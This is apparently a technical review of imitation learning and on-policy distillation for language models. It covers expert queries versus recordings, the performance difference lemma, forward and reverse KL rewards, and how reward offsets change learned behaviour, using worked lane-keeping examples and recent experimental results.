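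Suppose an expert turns left at a junction where the learner can go left, straight on or right. One candidate assigns a value of 1 to left and straight on, and 0 to right. Another assigns 0 to left and 1 to the other two. A learner that chooses at random averages 2/3 under both. The expert beats this average by 1/3 under the first candidate and trails it by 2/3 under the second, so OVI picks the first and moves probability from right to the other two actions. OVI can stop when the learner goes left half the time and straight on half the time, whereas DAgger would continue until the learner always went left.

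Going straight on is as good as turning left only if the expert takes over afterwards. A learner with only recordings has never seen what the expert does on that road, whereas OVI takes that road and queries the expert there. Viano and colleagues construct tasks with two steps and only two candidate value functions, where any method that relies on recordings still needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of states. They also describe a task with three states where methods that derive their policy from value functions can't match the expert, however many recordings they have. The table shows which kinds of knowledge allow efficient learning in general.

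| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | Queries in the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Yes (cloning) | Yes (DAgger) |

The reward function isn't enough because it shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them. For value functions, recordings aren't enough unless the expert is optimal and its own runs cover the relevant states widely. Viano and colleagues don't expect this to be common in practice.

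To test the idea, they trained experts on four simple control tasks from Gymnasium, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with between 2 and 64 units in each. Methods that could not query the expert received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI received 10 rounds of expert labels on their own trajectories. Each result is an average over 50 repetitions. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did best at every width and still performed well with only two units per layer. SPOIL, which learns value functions from expert trajectories alone, generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

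DAgger also queries the expert, so its decline suggests that querying isn't enough for a small network that has to copy every action. In an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI reached the expert's return much sooner than DAgger, although its behaviour never became more similar to the expert's.

The tasks are small, and the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps. The guarantee for the full algorithm is also weak, because its bound on the number of queries grows with H⁵. OVI might suit language models, where a small student can rarely represent its teacher, but Viano and colleagues leave that as an open question.

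### Advice about unfamiliar states

Both sets of results explain why asking the expert can help, but *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't explain why on-policy distillation is often fragile in practice. One likely reason is that distribution shift now affects the teacher, which has to give feedback on half-finished answers it would never have written itself.

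*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by having teachers finish answers that students had started. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of competition problems. The "adapted" rows show the same teachers after extra training.

| | Teacher starts from scratch | Student wrote the first 50% | Student wrote the first 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
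| Qwen3-4B | 61.0 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, adapted | 54.4 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| Its student, working alone | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.6 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| The same teacher, adapted | 49.1 | 43.4 | 43.8 |
| Its student, working alone | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

The student rows are constant because a student that continues its own half-finished answer is writing one of its usual answers. They are the baseline for measuring the teacher's advantage at each point. Qwen3-4B leads its student by 48.5 percentage points on a fresh problem but by only 9.9 near the end of the student's answer.

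Unfamiliarity probably does not explain all of this decline. A long wrong beginning is hard for anyone to recover from, and the experiment did not include equally long beginnings from another source for comparison. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates right answers from wrong ones and finds a marked decline when the student's answer is wrong. It therefore uses the teacher's advice on the whole answer when the student succeeds, but only on the first part when the student fails. *O²PD* (2026) also reports the reverse effect, that the student finishes correctly more often when the teacher writes a longer beginning.

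Zhang, Zhang and colleagues address this by training the teacher in the states where it has to give advice. They collect answers from the student, cut each one off at a random point, and let the teacher continue. They train the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final answer is right, so it can correct or abandon the student's reasoning. They then freeze the teacher and run on-policy distillation as usual.

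The student reached 35.3% with the adapted Qwen3-4B as teacher and 31.5% with the original. Extra reinforcement learning doesn't explain the gain, because a teacher that had the same amount of training on fresh problems brought the student to only 32.0%. The adapted teacher helped the student more even though its own accuracy on fresh problems had dropped by 6.6 points. In the DeepSeek pair, the original teacher barely helped, raising the student from 29.6% to 30.2%. The adapted teacher raised it to 33.2%, but a teacher with extra training on fresh problems did almost as well, at 32.4%. In a third pair, the gain was only 0.8 points, which could be chance because each student was trained only once.

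*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes SCOUT, a method that periodically retrains the teacher during distillation on the student's current outputs.

A less demanding solution is to ignore the teacher once its feedback stops being useful. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) take the student's four most probable tokens and measure how far the teacher's score for the one it ranks highest exceeds its score for the next. This margin tends to shrink as an answer goes on. When it drops clearly, they leave the rest of the answer out of training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 40.1%, compared with 36.8% when the student was trained with feedback on the whole answer.

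Most of that gain is possible without a clever rule. Stopping every answer after a fixed number of tokens gave between 38.6% and 39.4%, depending on the number. Stopping at points borrowed at random from other answers gave 38.0%, so the position matters somewhat.

However, a teacher's accuracy may not be the best measure of its advice. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that teachers given further training improved their students even on problems the teachers never solved, while teachers trained with the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems they always solved. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which can be useful even when the finished solution is wrong.

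### Choosing between queries and recordings

Collecting more demonstrations is better if the learner can represent the expert's policy and the expert makes a mistake less than about once per trajectory. Demonstrations are also easier to use. In Sriraman and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, cloning took about 3 hours per training run and the interactive methods took about 24, although the researchers attribute the difference to their unoptimised setup.

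Asking the expert is better than collecting more demonstrations when the learner could use little of what the extra demonstrations contain, either because almost every long run includes a slip or because the expert's usual solutions are beyond the learner's ability. The expert must also be helpful in the states where the learner asks. Developers can check this before training by having the expert finish some of the learner's partial answers and comparing the accuracy of the results with the learner's own.

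If the teacher's lead has almost disappeared, combining demonstrations with teacher feedback may work better. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), the student continues from the start of a recorded teacher trajectory for only one step before the teacher scores it. This worked better than having the student generate the whole trajectory when the gap between the models was large, and equally well when the teacher was already reliable. Starting from a larger or stronger model's recordings produced worse students than starting from the teacher's own.

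## What changes when each step is scored against what the expert would do there?

DAgger and on-policy distillation score each action against what the expert would do in the state the learner has reached. A simpler reward compares the learner with a recording of the expert, one step at a time. Both approaches can train a learner on the states it reaches itself, but they produce different behaviour.

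### Three rewards for one car

Suppose the car is 1 metre right of the lane centre (x = 1), on the road with g = 1, and drives parallel to the lane with steering u = 0. The recording shows x = 0 and u = 0 at every step, but the expert would steer −0.5 from x = 1. Each reward below is minus the squared difference between the learner's value and a reference. The last two columns give totals over 100 steps, starting from x = 1.

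| Reference | Reward at x = 1, u = 0 | Best steering at x = 1 | Total for the parallel car | Total for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action at this step | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Recorded position at this step | −1 | −1 | −100 | −1.33 |
| Expert's action in this state | −0.25 | −0.5 | −25 | 0 |

When the recorded action is the reference, the parallel car gets a perfect score at any constant displacement, so the score does not reward returning to the expert's path. The expert would score worse from the same position, because its corrections would differ from the recorded zeros. Training on the learner's own states does not fix this.

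Scoring against the recorded position does penalise the displacement. But −x² doesn't include the current steering, u, which only affects the next position, x + u. The algorithm therefore has to work out how steering changes later positions. A *differentiable simulator* supplies the derivatives of its own physics, so the algorithm can calculate this effect directly. At x = 1 and u = 0, the derivative of −(x + u)² with respect to u is −2, so the car should steer left. Without such a simulator, policy-gradient methods have to estimate the effect from many runs.

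In *Imitation Learning via Differentiable Physics*, Chen, Ma and Xu (2022) trained simulated robots to match an expert's states and varied how many steps of physics the gradient passed through. Their "ant" robot scored 110 with one step, 584 with ten and −16 with 100. A one-step gradient leaves out the later effects of an action, while gradients tend to explode across 100 steps.

Position matching also teaches a different manoeuvre. At x = 1, the steering that scores best is −1, which returns the car to the centre line in a single step, whereas the expert would return gradually. The recording doesn't show how the expert gets back to its recorded positions. *DiffMimic* (2023) matches recorded motions step by step through a differentiable simulator. It starts each run in the first recorded state and puts recorded states into the run in place of the learner's own. This keeps the learner close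 to the recording, where the targets make sense.

When the reward compares each action with what the expert would do in the current state, its derivative with respect to u is −2(u + 0.5x), which is −1 at x = 1 and u = 0. The derivative points left immediately, can be computed without a model of the road, and reaches zero when u matches the expert's steering. However, somebody has to know what the expert would do at x = 1.

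### Matching the nearest point of a recording

Scoring against a time-indexed reference also penalises a learner that is merely early or late. A walking robot half a stride behind the recording has the wrong foot forward at every step, even if it walks perfectly. Many methods therefore compare each state with the nearest recorded state, whatever its step number.

Chen and colleagues use a loss that adds two average distances. The *deviation* term measures how far each learner state is from the nearest expert state. Alone, it would let the learner stay close to a few expert states and ignore the rest, so a *coverage* term measures how far each expert state is from the nearest learner state. They compared this loss with step-by-step matching, using one demonstration per task and a policy first trained by cloning. Higher scores are better.

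| Task | Both nearest-state terms | Coverage term only | Step-by-step matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 583.8 | 561.0 | 514.1 |
| Hopper | 242.3 | 240.0 | 173.4 |
| Humanoid | 715.1 | 705.0 | 542.9 |
| Reacher | −23.2 | −75.4 | −22.0 |

Nearest-state matching did clearly better on the three walking and hopping tasks and slightly worse on the reaching task. Most of the gain on those three tasks remained without the deviation term. It seems to have helped that the learner no longer had to match the recording's timing but still had to pass near every recorded state.

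Matching the learner's state to the nearest single expert state can still mislead, because the same pose may occur in several phases of a movement. In *FOCUS*, Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues (2026) compare a short stretch of the learner's run with several stretches of the expert's and give most weight to the closest match. In one test, they paired a stretch of walking with another that was half a stride out of phase. When they added seven random alternatives, the closest match had a compatible phase in 46% to 72% of cases, and the average phase error fell by a factor of three to five.

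A reward that ignores when the expert reached each state can fail when order matters. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* that one common matching reward gives the same score whether the learner visits the recorded states in order or in reverse. Another lets the learner wait at an intermediate stage until the last few frames. Their own reward, ORCA, is the estimated probability that the learner has passed through all the earlier frames in order and is now at the last one.

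On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with a video that ran at normal speed for the first fifth and five to ten times faster after that, policies trained with ORCA earned 0.50 of the expert's return on average. The best frame-matching reward, which was based on the assumption that learner and video kept the same pace, earned 0.11. When the video ran at normal speed throughout, ORCA still worked better if training began with that same-pace reward, reaching 0.57 with this first stage and only 0.33 without it. In one task, the policy trained without the first stage went straight to push a bottle and never picked up the stick it was supposed to push with.

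A nearest-point method can also look up actions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the recorded state closest to the learner's and stores the expert's action there, along with the learner's own action and the environment's reward. This is closer to a state-dependent reference, but only where the recording contains a nearby state. In the lane example, the recorded state nearest to x = 1 is x = 0, where the expert steered 0, so the lookup returns the useless reference from the first row of the table. Nearest-point matching solves the timing problem, but it cannot supply recovery actions that are missing from the recording.

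### The performance difference lemma

Even when the expert is available at every state, the distance between the learner's action and the expert's may not be the right score. The *performance difference lemma* gives the exact score. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford, and OVI starts from a version of it.

Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expert's value function at step t, where the learner takes action a and the expert then takes over. Let Vₜ(s) be the expected return if the expert also chooses the action in s. The difference,

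Aₜ(s, a) = Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)

is the expert's advantage for that action. It is negative when a is worse than leaving the expert in charge. The lemma states that

J(learner) − J(expert) = Σₜ E[ Aₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ],  sₜ, aₜ ~ learner's runs

Ross and Bagnell prove this by handing control from one policy to the other one step later each time, as in the argument for recoverability. Adding up along a single run is shorter. After the learner takes action aₜ, it receives rₜ and reaches sₜ₊₁, from which the expert would earn Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) on average. Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) is therefore the average of rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁), and

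Σₜ E[ Aₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ ( rₜ + Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Vₜ(sₜ) ) ]

Each V from step 2 to step H appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the value after step H is zero. Only E[Σₜ rₜ] − E[V₁(s₁)] remains. The first term is J(learner), and the second is J(expert) because the learner and the expert start from the same distribution of states. This completes the proof.

The lemma holds for any two policies, so we could swap the roles. The gap would then be the average of the learner's advantages over the expert's states, but those advantages change whenever the learner does. In the version above, the score stays fixed during training and only the states vary.

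### Why distance to the expert's action is only a substitute

Take the task reward −x² for the car. With many steps left, the expert's value at x is −(x² + x²/4 + x²/16 + …) = −(4/3)x². If the learner's steering differs from the expert's by d, so that u = −0.5x + d, a little algebra gives

A(x, u) = −(4/3)·(x·d + d²)

On the centre line, where x = 0, this is a constant times the squared distance to the expert's action. Away from the centre, the term x·d makes the direction of the difference matter.

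| Steering at x = 1 | Minus squared distance to expert's action | Expert's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −1 |
| −0.5 (the expert's) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.25 | +0.33 |

The squared distance penalises the two deviations equally, but driving on in parallel loses a full point, while returning to the centre at once beats the expert. The advantages also add up as the lemma requires. Over 100 steps, the parallel car has a return of −100 and the expert −1.33. The parallel car's advantages are close to −1 until the last few steps, when less time is left to benefit from a correction, and they sum to exactly −98.67, the difference between the two returns.

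Using the exact score requires knowing the expert's values. AggreVaTe estimates them by letting the expert finish the run, but Viano and colleagues point out that a learner without access to rewards has no direct way to estimate them. Most methods therefore use a measure of disagreement with the expert instead.

### From whole runs to a reward for each token

On-policy distillation gets its measure of disagreement by comparing the probabilities of whole runs. Write P(τ) for the probability that the learner produces the run τ, and Pᴱ(τ) for the expert's probability. The *reverse KL divergence* averages over the learner's runs:

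KL(P ‖ Pᴱ) = E[ log P(τ) − log Pᴱ(τ) ],  τ ~ P

As in the policy gradient, the starting state and the environment's responses drop out, here because they are the same for learner and expert. Only the policies' choices remain:

KL(P ‖ Pᴱ) = E[ Σₜ ( log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log πᴱ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising a return in which each step earns

r(s, a) = log πᴱ(a | s) − log π(a | s)

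*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) derives this reward for language models, where each action is a token. Suppose the expert gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The first token earns log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 and the second earns log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39. The learner's average reward is 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31. This average is never positive, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree.

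The third reward for the car is a special case of the log-ratio reward. If both policies draw their steering from normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the average log-ratio reward is minus the squared distance between the means, divided by 2σ².

The reward contains the learner's own probability, which was a problem when we wrote cloning as a policy gradient but is harmless here. Differentiating the reward adds −∇log π(a | s), which averages to zero over the learner's actions, so the ordinary policy gradient is correct. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gets the same result with an extra constant of 1 next to the log ratio, and drops the constant for the same reason.

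*OPRD* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes three ways to compute the signal. The most common uses only the token the student wrote, which takes little compute and is correct on average but noisy. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the student gives each 0.5, the signal from a single token is about +0.02 or −0.02, while the average is −0.0002. The noise in one sample is a hundred times the quantity it estimates, and the problem gets worse as the student approaches the teacher. Comparing the full distributions removes this noise but uses far more memory, since a vocabulary can exceed 150,000 tokens. A compromise is to compare only the student's few most probable tokens, which introduces some bias.

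### Whose states, and which direction

If we average over the expert's runs instead, the same calculation splits the forward KL into a sum of per-step forward KLs, measured in the expert's states. Comparing whole runs thus ties the choice of states to the direction of the KL. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer can choose the two separately:

| | Forward KL (averages over the expert's actions) | Reverse KL (averages over the learner's actions) |
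|---|---|---|
| **Expert's states** | Behaviour cloning, with the expert's probabilities as labels | A form of offline reinforcement learning with the log-ratio reward |
| **Learner's states** | DAgger, with the expert's probabilities as labels | On-policy distillation |

The losses in the top left and bottom right cells each measure a distance between the two policies' distributions over whole runs. The other two losses take states from one policy and average over the other policy's actions, so a small loss there does not by itself mean that the distributions over runs are close.

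*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) concludes that forward KL is robust to whose text the learner trains on, while reverse KL depends on it strongly and benefits more from the learner's own text. For forward KL, as for the log loss, the gradient with respect to a token's raw score always lies between −1 and 1. The gradient for reverse KL includes the log ratio of the learner's probability to the expert's, which can be very large when the learner gives a token high probability and the expert gives it almost none.

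### Treating the visited states as fixed

The policy gradient for the log-ratio reward should weight each action by Gₜ, the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GR-OPD*, split this weight into two parts:

∇J = E[ Σₜ rₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] + E[ Σₜ (rₜ₊₁ + … + r_H) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The first part makes the learner agree with the expert in the states it has visited, and the second changes which states it visits. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes how on-policy distillation commonly keeps only the first part, by treating the sampled text as fixed data when differentiating. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the result is the exact gradient of a different objective, in which the states do not depend on the policy.

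If the learner can copy the expert everywhere, the shortcut doesn't change the optimum, because both parts of the gradient are zero once the learner matches the expert. The shortcut matters when the learner can't do this. Suppose the expert turns left or right at a fork with equal probability. The learner can drive the left road just as the expert does, but on the right road its unavoidable disagreements add up to a log ratio of 2. If the learner also turns each way half the time, it matches the expert at the fork, so the fixed-states gradient is zero there. The full gradient includes the later disagreements on the right road and moves the learner towards turning left 88% of the time, which minimises the total log ratio.

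In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that the fixed-states gradient can lead to lower task reward than the full gradient. In their two-step problem, the student and teacher disagree on only one branch. The fixed-states gradient leaves the student's first choice unchanged, with an expected reward of 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5.

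### When the learner seeks out easy agreement

The full gradient rewards a learner for reaching states where it agrees with the expert, even if the task goes badly there. Imagine a winding road on which the learner's unavoidable disagreements with the expert add up to 10 over a run. The expert pulls into a lay-by at the start of the road once in 1,000 runs. Both expert and learner stay put once parked, so they no longer disagree. Turning in adds log(1/0.001) = 6.9 to the learner's total, less than the 10 from driving on. The policy that minimises the reverse KL over whole runs therefore parks in 96% of them. With fixed states, the learner would park as rarely as the expert does.

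Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest a similar problem in language models. They gave every token in an answer the same credit, based on a weighted average of the log-ratio rewards across the whole answer. The average counts later tokens less, whereas the plain sum would correctly estimate the full gradient. In all five teacher-student pairs, accuracy rose briefly and then fell, while answers grew towards the maximum length. Wang and colleagues suggest that repetitive or roundabout text may score above the answer's average without advancing the solution.

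The remedy removes most or all of the score that answers to the same problem share. It also gives each token 0.99 times the weight of the one before it. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student from the same family, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 45.1%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Without the decay in token weight, training again led to longer answers and falling accuracy.

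These gains are limited evidence that the second part of the gradient helps. The method also changes how it scales the rewards, which could help by itself. And because the decay starts at the beginning of the answer, the first 300 tokens carry about 95% of the weight in an answer of several thousand tokens, so a token near the end gets credit mostly for how well the beginning went.

Agrawal and colleagues also include the second part, but with the forward direction. Their loss is the *cross-entropy*, the log loss averaged over the teacher's actions in the student's states. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% after five hours of training, compared with 73.0% for a reverse-KL method with fixed states.

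Combining cross-entropy with the full gradient can reward a learner for departing from the expert, because even a perfect copy incurs loss wherever the expert acts randomly. Suppose an expert turns left or right at a fork with equal probability, always drives straight on the left road, and tosses a coin at each of ten junctions on the right. A perfect copy has a loss of 0.69 at the fork and 6.93 on the right road, or 4.16 on average. A learner that goes left 90% of the time and copies the expert everywhere else has a loss of only 1.90, because it more often reaches states where the expert is predictable. Measuring disagreement at later steps with KL instead would remove this incentive, since a perfect copy would have zero loss at those steps.

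### A bad policy that makes a good one look worse

With fixed states, the learner can also get stuck with a bad policy. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove this with a two-step example with two candidate policies. Here is a version with a car, using one possible choice of their numbers. Half of the runs start at a junction with a side road. The other half start elsewhere, where the bad policy matches the expert and the good one makes a tiny error.

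| | Expert | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the side road | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.99995 |
| Probability of braking hard once on it | 0.000000002 | 0.99995 | 0.000000002 |
| Reverse KL over the policy's own runs | 0 | 0.07 | 2.5 |

The good policy drives very badly on the side road but almost never takes it, while the bad policy nearly always takes it and then drives exactly as the expert would.

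Suppose training starts with the bad policy. The algorithm collects that policy's runs, asks the expert what to do in every state, and picks the policy that disagrees least with the expert. In a run that turns onto the side road, the bad policy has a disagreement of 5, all of it at the junction. The good policy agrees with the expert at the junction but would have a disagreement of 20 on the side road. Averaged over both kinds of start, the disagreement is 2.5 for the bad policy and 10 for the good one, so the algorithm keeps the bad policy and collects more runs of the same kind. A run in which the bad policy stays on the main road would favour the good policy, but it occurs about once in 44,000. If training had started with the good policy, the algorithm would have kept it.

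The left-or-right task of Laskey and colleagues had the same weakness, and a few more demonstrations at the start usually fixed it. The new result holds for forward KL, reverse KL, mixtures of the two and clipped versions, and for algorithms that use all past runs or only the latest ones. If the starting policy is chosen at random, the bad policy remains with a probability of at least a quarter, even after many runs.

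The solution is to count a state less if the policy under evaluation would rarely reach it. Liu and colleagues multiply the loss at each state by

min( 1, P(the run so far | policy under evaluation) / P(the run so far | policy that produced it) )

The good policy takes the side road about 0.0067 times as often as the bad one, so its disagreement of 20 counts as only 0.13, compared with 5 for the bad policy. Capping the weight at 1 keeps a rare run from counting too heavily. The algorithm also caps each run's total disagreement at 1 and chooses policies at random during training, favouring those with low losses so far. Its guarantee is the best possible up to a constant factor, but it has to keep a score for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a neural network. The paper leaves a practical version to future work.

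### Expert recordings and the kind of feedback

In the side-road example, recordings of the expert would have settled the matter, since the expert rarely turns off. On its runs, the good policy has an average disagreement of 0.07 and the bad one 2.5. Liu and colleagues ask more generally whether reverse KL requires the learner's own runs at all. Their guarantees have the form

reverse KL of the learner ≤ C₁ · (reverse KL of the best available policy) + C₂ · log(N/δ) / T

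where N is the number of policies, T the number of runs and δ the permitted probability of failure. Let B be the logarithm of the largest factor by which any available policy's probability of a run can exceed the expert's. The table shows how the smallest possible C₂ grows, leaving out constants. Here m is the number of actions, the number of policies or e^B, whichever is smallest.

| | Expert gives its probabilities for all actions | Expert gives its probability for the chosen action only |
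|---|---|---|
| **Expert's runs** | B | B |
| **Learner's runs** | B | at least B·m / (1 + log m) |

The bottom right cell is the form of on-policy distillation that Yang and colleagues call the most common, and it has the worst guarantee. Suppose the expert strongly prefers one of 1,000 tokens. A recording of the expert shows that token immediately. A learner that picks its own tokens learns only that each one it tries is unlikely, and may need hundreds of tries to find the right one. If the learner can see the expert's probabilities for all 1,000 tokens, one query is enough.

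If the learner can't represent the expert, minimising the average reverse KL over the expert's states can make C₁ grow like B², because the recordings may include states that a good policy would never reach. Capping each run's total disagreement at 1 reduces this growth to B. B may also grow with the length of the run, so C₁ may still depend on run length even though H doesn't appear in the table.

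These results seem to contradict Zhang, Gai and colleagues' finding that a learner too small to copy its expert can need queries, but the two rest on different measures of success. In their example, the only solution the student can learn makes up one in 1,000 of the teacher's answers. A student that always writes that solution is always right, yet its reverse KL is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. If that is the best available policy, the first term of the bound is already large, and the bound is almost uninformative about whether the student solves the problem.

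### Doing better than the expert

A score that measures only agreement with the expert is highest when the learner equals the expert, so it can't reward anything better, whereas a task reward can. In the lane example, a car that returns to the centre in one step from x = 1 has a return of −1, while the expert gets −1.33. Only the task reward (or an advantage computed from it) ranks the one-step correction higher. The log-ratio reward would push the car back towards the expert's slower correction.

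The lemma shows how a learner can use the expert to do better than the expert does. In each state, some action has an expert's advantage of at least zero, because the advantages of the expert's own choices average zero. If the learner always takes the action with the highest advantage, the sum of its advantages can't be negative, so it does at least as well as the expert. *Convergence of Value Aggregation* treats imitation as one approximate step of improvement from the expert. The expert need not be good, and could even be the learner's own starting policy.

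Agreement with the expert can also be a misleading measure of progress while the student is still worse than the expert. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step reducing the reverse KL to a better teacher can lower the student's reward. The following numbers give an example.

| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
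| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.505 |
| Student after a reverse-KL step | 0.017 | 0.393 | 0.590 | 0.214 |
| Student after a forward-KL step | 0.059 | 0.442 | 0.499 | 0.280 |

The steps are idealised natural-gradient steps, which adjust the probabilities directly. The reverse-KL step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by a power of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The student overuses the mediocre answer, so that answer's probability drops sharply. The excellent answer starts with so little probability that even a large relative increase adds less than one percentage point, and most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. The forward-KL step moves each of the student's probabilities a tenth of the way towards the teacher's, which raises the average reward because the teacher's policy is better.

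## When does adding a constant to the reward change what is learned?

Scores that measure disagreement with an expert average zero at best, so a developer may want to add a constant to give good steps a positive reward. This *reward offset*, c, raises the reward of every action in every state by the same amount. It is often harmless, but it can also make a car learn to crash, or turn reinforcement learning into something close to plain cloning.

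### Offsets and the length of a run

Let T be the number of steps in a run, which may now vary. Adding c to every reward changes the undiscounted objective to

E[ Σₜ (rₜ + c) ] = J(θ) + c · E[T]

If every run lasts H steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds cH to the total reward of every policy. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the exact gradient, because cH doesn't depend on the policy parameters θ. If the policy influences when a run ends, the constant can change the ranking, because it favours longer runs when c is positive and shorter runs when c is negative.

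Suppose the learner drives 0.71 metres from the centre, where the reward −x² is about −0.5 per step, and a crash ends the run. The table compares continuing to drive at that distance with crashing after four steps.

| | Steps | Return, c = 0 | Return, c = 0.5 | Return, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 100 | −50 | 0 | 50 |
| Crashes | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Without an offset, crashing gives a higher return than driving on, because the car gets 0 instead of −0.5 for each of the 96 steps it misses. A car that stayed on the centre line would do better than either, with a return of 0. But the learner has to stay within about 14 centimetres of the centre before driving for 100 steps gives a higher return than crashing. Until then, crashing is the easier way to raise the return. With an offset of 1, the car that keeps driving gets a higher return than the one that crashes.

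In other tasks, a positive constant can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a car earns 10 points for parking, which ends the run, and it can either park at step 5 or circle until step 100 and then park. Adding c = −0.1 to the reward at each step gives a total of 9.5 for parking early and 0 for circling. Adding c = 1 gives 15 for parking early and 110 for circling, so the learner puts off parking for as long as it can. Discounting doesn't necessarily fix this. With γ = 0.99, one point per step forever is worth 100 points, ten times the reward for parking.

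### Imitation rewards with a built-in sign

Some imitation methods build an unintended offset into the reward. In adversarial imitation, a classifier called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner, and the learner gets a higher reward for steps that look more like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined the usual reward formulas. The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it encourages the learner to stay in the task, while log D is never positive and encourages the learner to leave.

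They illustrate the first problem with an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner returns from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A perfectly trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. The rewards for these steps are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. The total reward is 1.79 for the expert's route and 2.48 for the detour, which includes the step from 1 to 2 twice. A discount factor of 0.99 hardly changes these totals.

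Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of the built-in offset on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends when it falls. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so every step earned the same reward of 0.69. This reward consisted only of the offset and contained no information about the expert, yet the robot reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behaviour cloning. A good result with an always-positive reward is therefore weak evidence that the learner has imitated the expert. The same reward formula failed completely on simulated robot-arm tasks that the arm should finish quickly, even with 600 expert trajectories.

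A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end its runs early.

The remedy is to keep giving rewards after a run ends. Kostrikov and colleagues add an *absorbing state*, which the learner enters when the run ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. The drawback, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), is that a finite task becomes an infinite one and needs extra code to handle the added state.

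Continuing to add the constant after an episode ends removes its effect on what is learned, but doesn't fix a bad reward. If the crashed car also receives c for the 96 steps it misses, both returns in the table rise by 100c, and crashing still has the higher return (−2 against −50 before the constant is added). Someone still has to choose the reward for the state after a crash. Adversarial imitation can learn it from the recordings, because they show whether the expert's runs end in a crash.

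### Additions that never change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a whole class of safe additions. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the intermediate potentials cancel, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma. If the potential is zero after the end, the total discounted addition is −Φ(s₁), where s₁ is the starting state. No policy can influence that, so the best policy stays the best.

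Without more knowledge of the task, no other kind of addition has this guarantee. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015) recounts a well-known failure in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward for ever. Suppose the added reward is instead based on a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal in metres, with γ = 1. Each metre towards the goal then earns a point and each metre away loses one, so a full loop earns no added reward.

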